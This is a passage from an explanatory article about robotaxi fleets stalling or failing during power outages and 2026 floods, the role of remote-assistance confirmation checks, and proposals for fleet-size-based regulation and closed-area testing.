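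A simple fallback controller can make one car safe but still leave a street blocked if every car switches to it at once. If the 520 standing cars in the example all tried to pull over, they would need 520 free spaces. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly warns in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that thousands of robotaxis stopping would be a problem in itself.

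### Floods and other stoppages in 2026

In April 2026, at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Waymo suspended service in those six cities after its cars drove onto flooded roads during storms in May. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles that month and tightened their weather restrictions.

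On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. In May, cars had failed by going ahead when they should have stopped, but this time they failed by stopping at the water and blocking traffic. It isn't clear whether the tighter restrictions were the reason they stopped.

San Francisco's mayor counted at least five Waymo robotaxis stranded by a storm, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm and suspended service at about 11 a.m. One passenger spoke to three specialists, who needed half an hour to get her car into the right-hand lane. She had reached help, so a shortage of specialists probably wasn't the main problem there, and more of them would not have helped much if none could find a way to move the car.

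Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm. Withdrawing the fleet early prevents stranded cars and a surge of requests, but only when someone can forecast the trouble, which nobody could have done for the substation fire.

### Stricter rules or fewer questions

Koopman argues that because robotaxis coped badly with a blackout, regulators should demand proof that they can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures. Both told Reuters, in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, that they want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size.

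Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile coverage and that regulators had created the problem by requiring a connection. He said less human interference would make the cars safer. Waymo has moved towards having its cars ask fewer questions, and describes its confirmation checks as a precaution from early deployment that it is now adapting to a larger fleet.

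The 7,000 crossings give this view some support, but Waymo hasn't published how many of them followed a confirmation or how often an agent's answer changed what a car did. Most of the checks were unnecessary if agents nearly always said yes, but if agents regularly stopped cars from making dangerous crossings, removing the checks would reduce traffic jams and cause more crashes.

The case for rules based on fleet size doesn't depend on those figures. Waymo writes that requests grow more slowly than the miles its cars drive, which helps on ordinary days. But in a blackout, every car in the area may ask the same question within minutes, so twice as many cars can mean twice the load. Backup agents would help with the extra load, but not with a failed mobile network.

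Since July 2026, California has required operators to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The rule would have shortened the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, but it sets no time limit for answering requests from the cars. A regulator could test the cars by switching off the traffic signals and remote assistance in a closed area, sending in a few dozen cars, and counting how many get out of the way without help.
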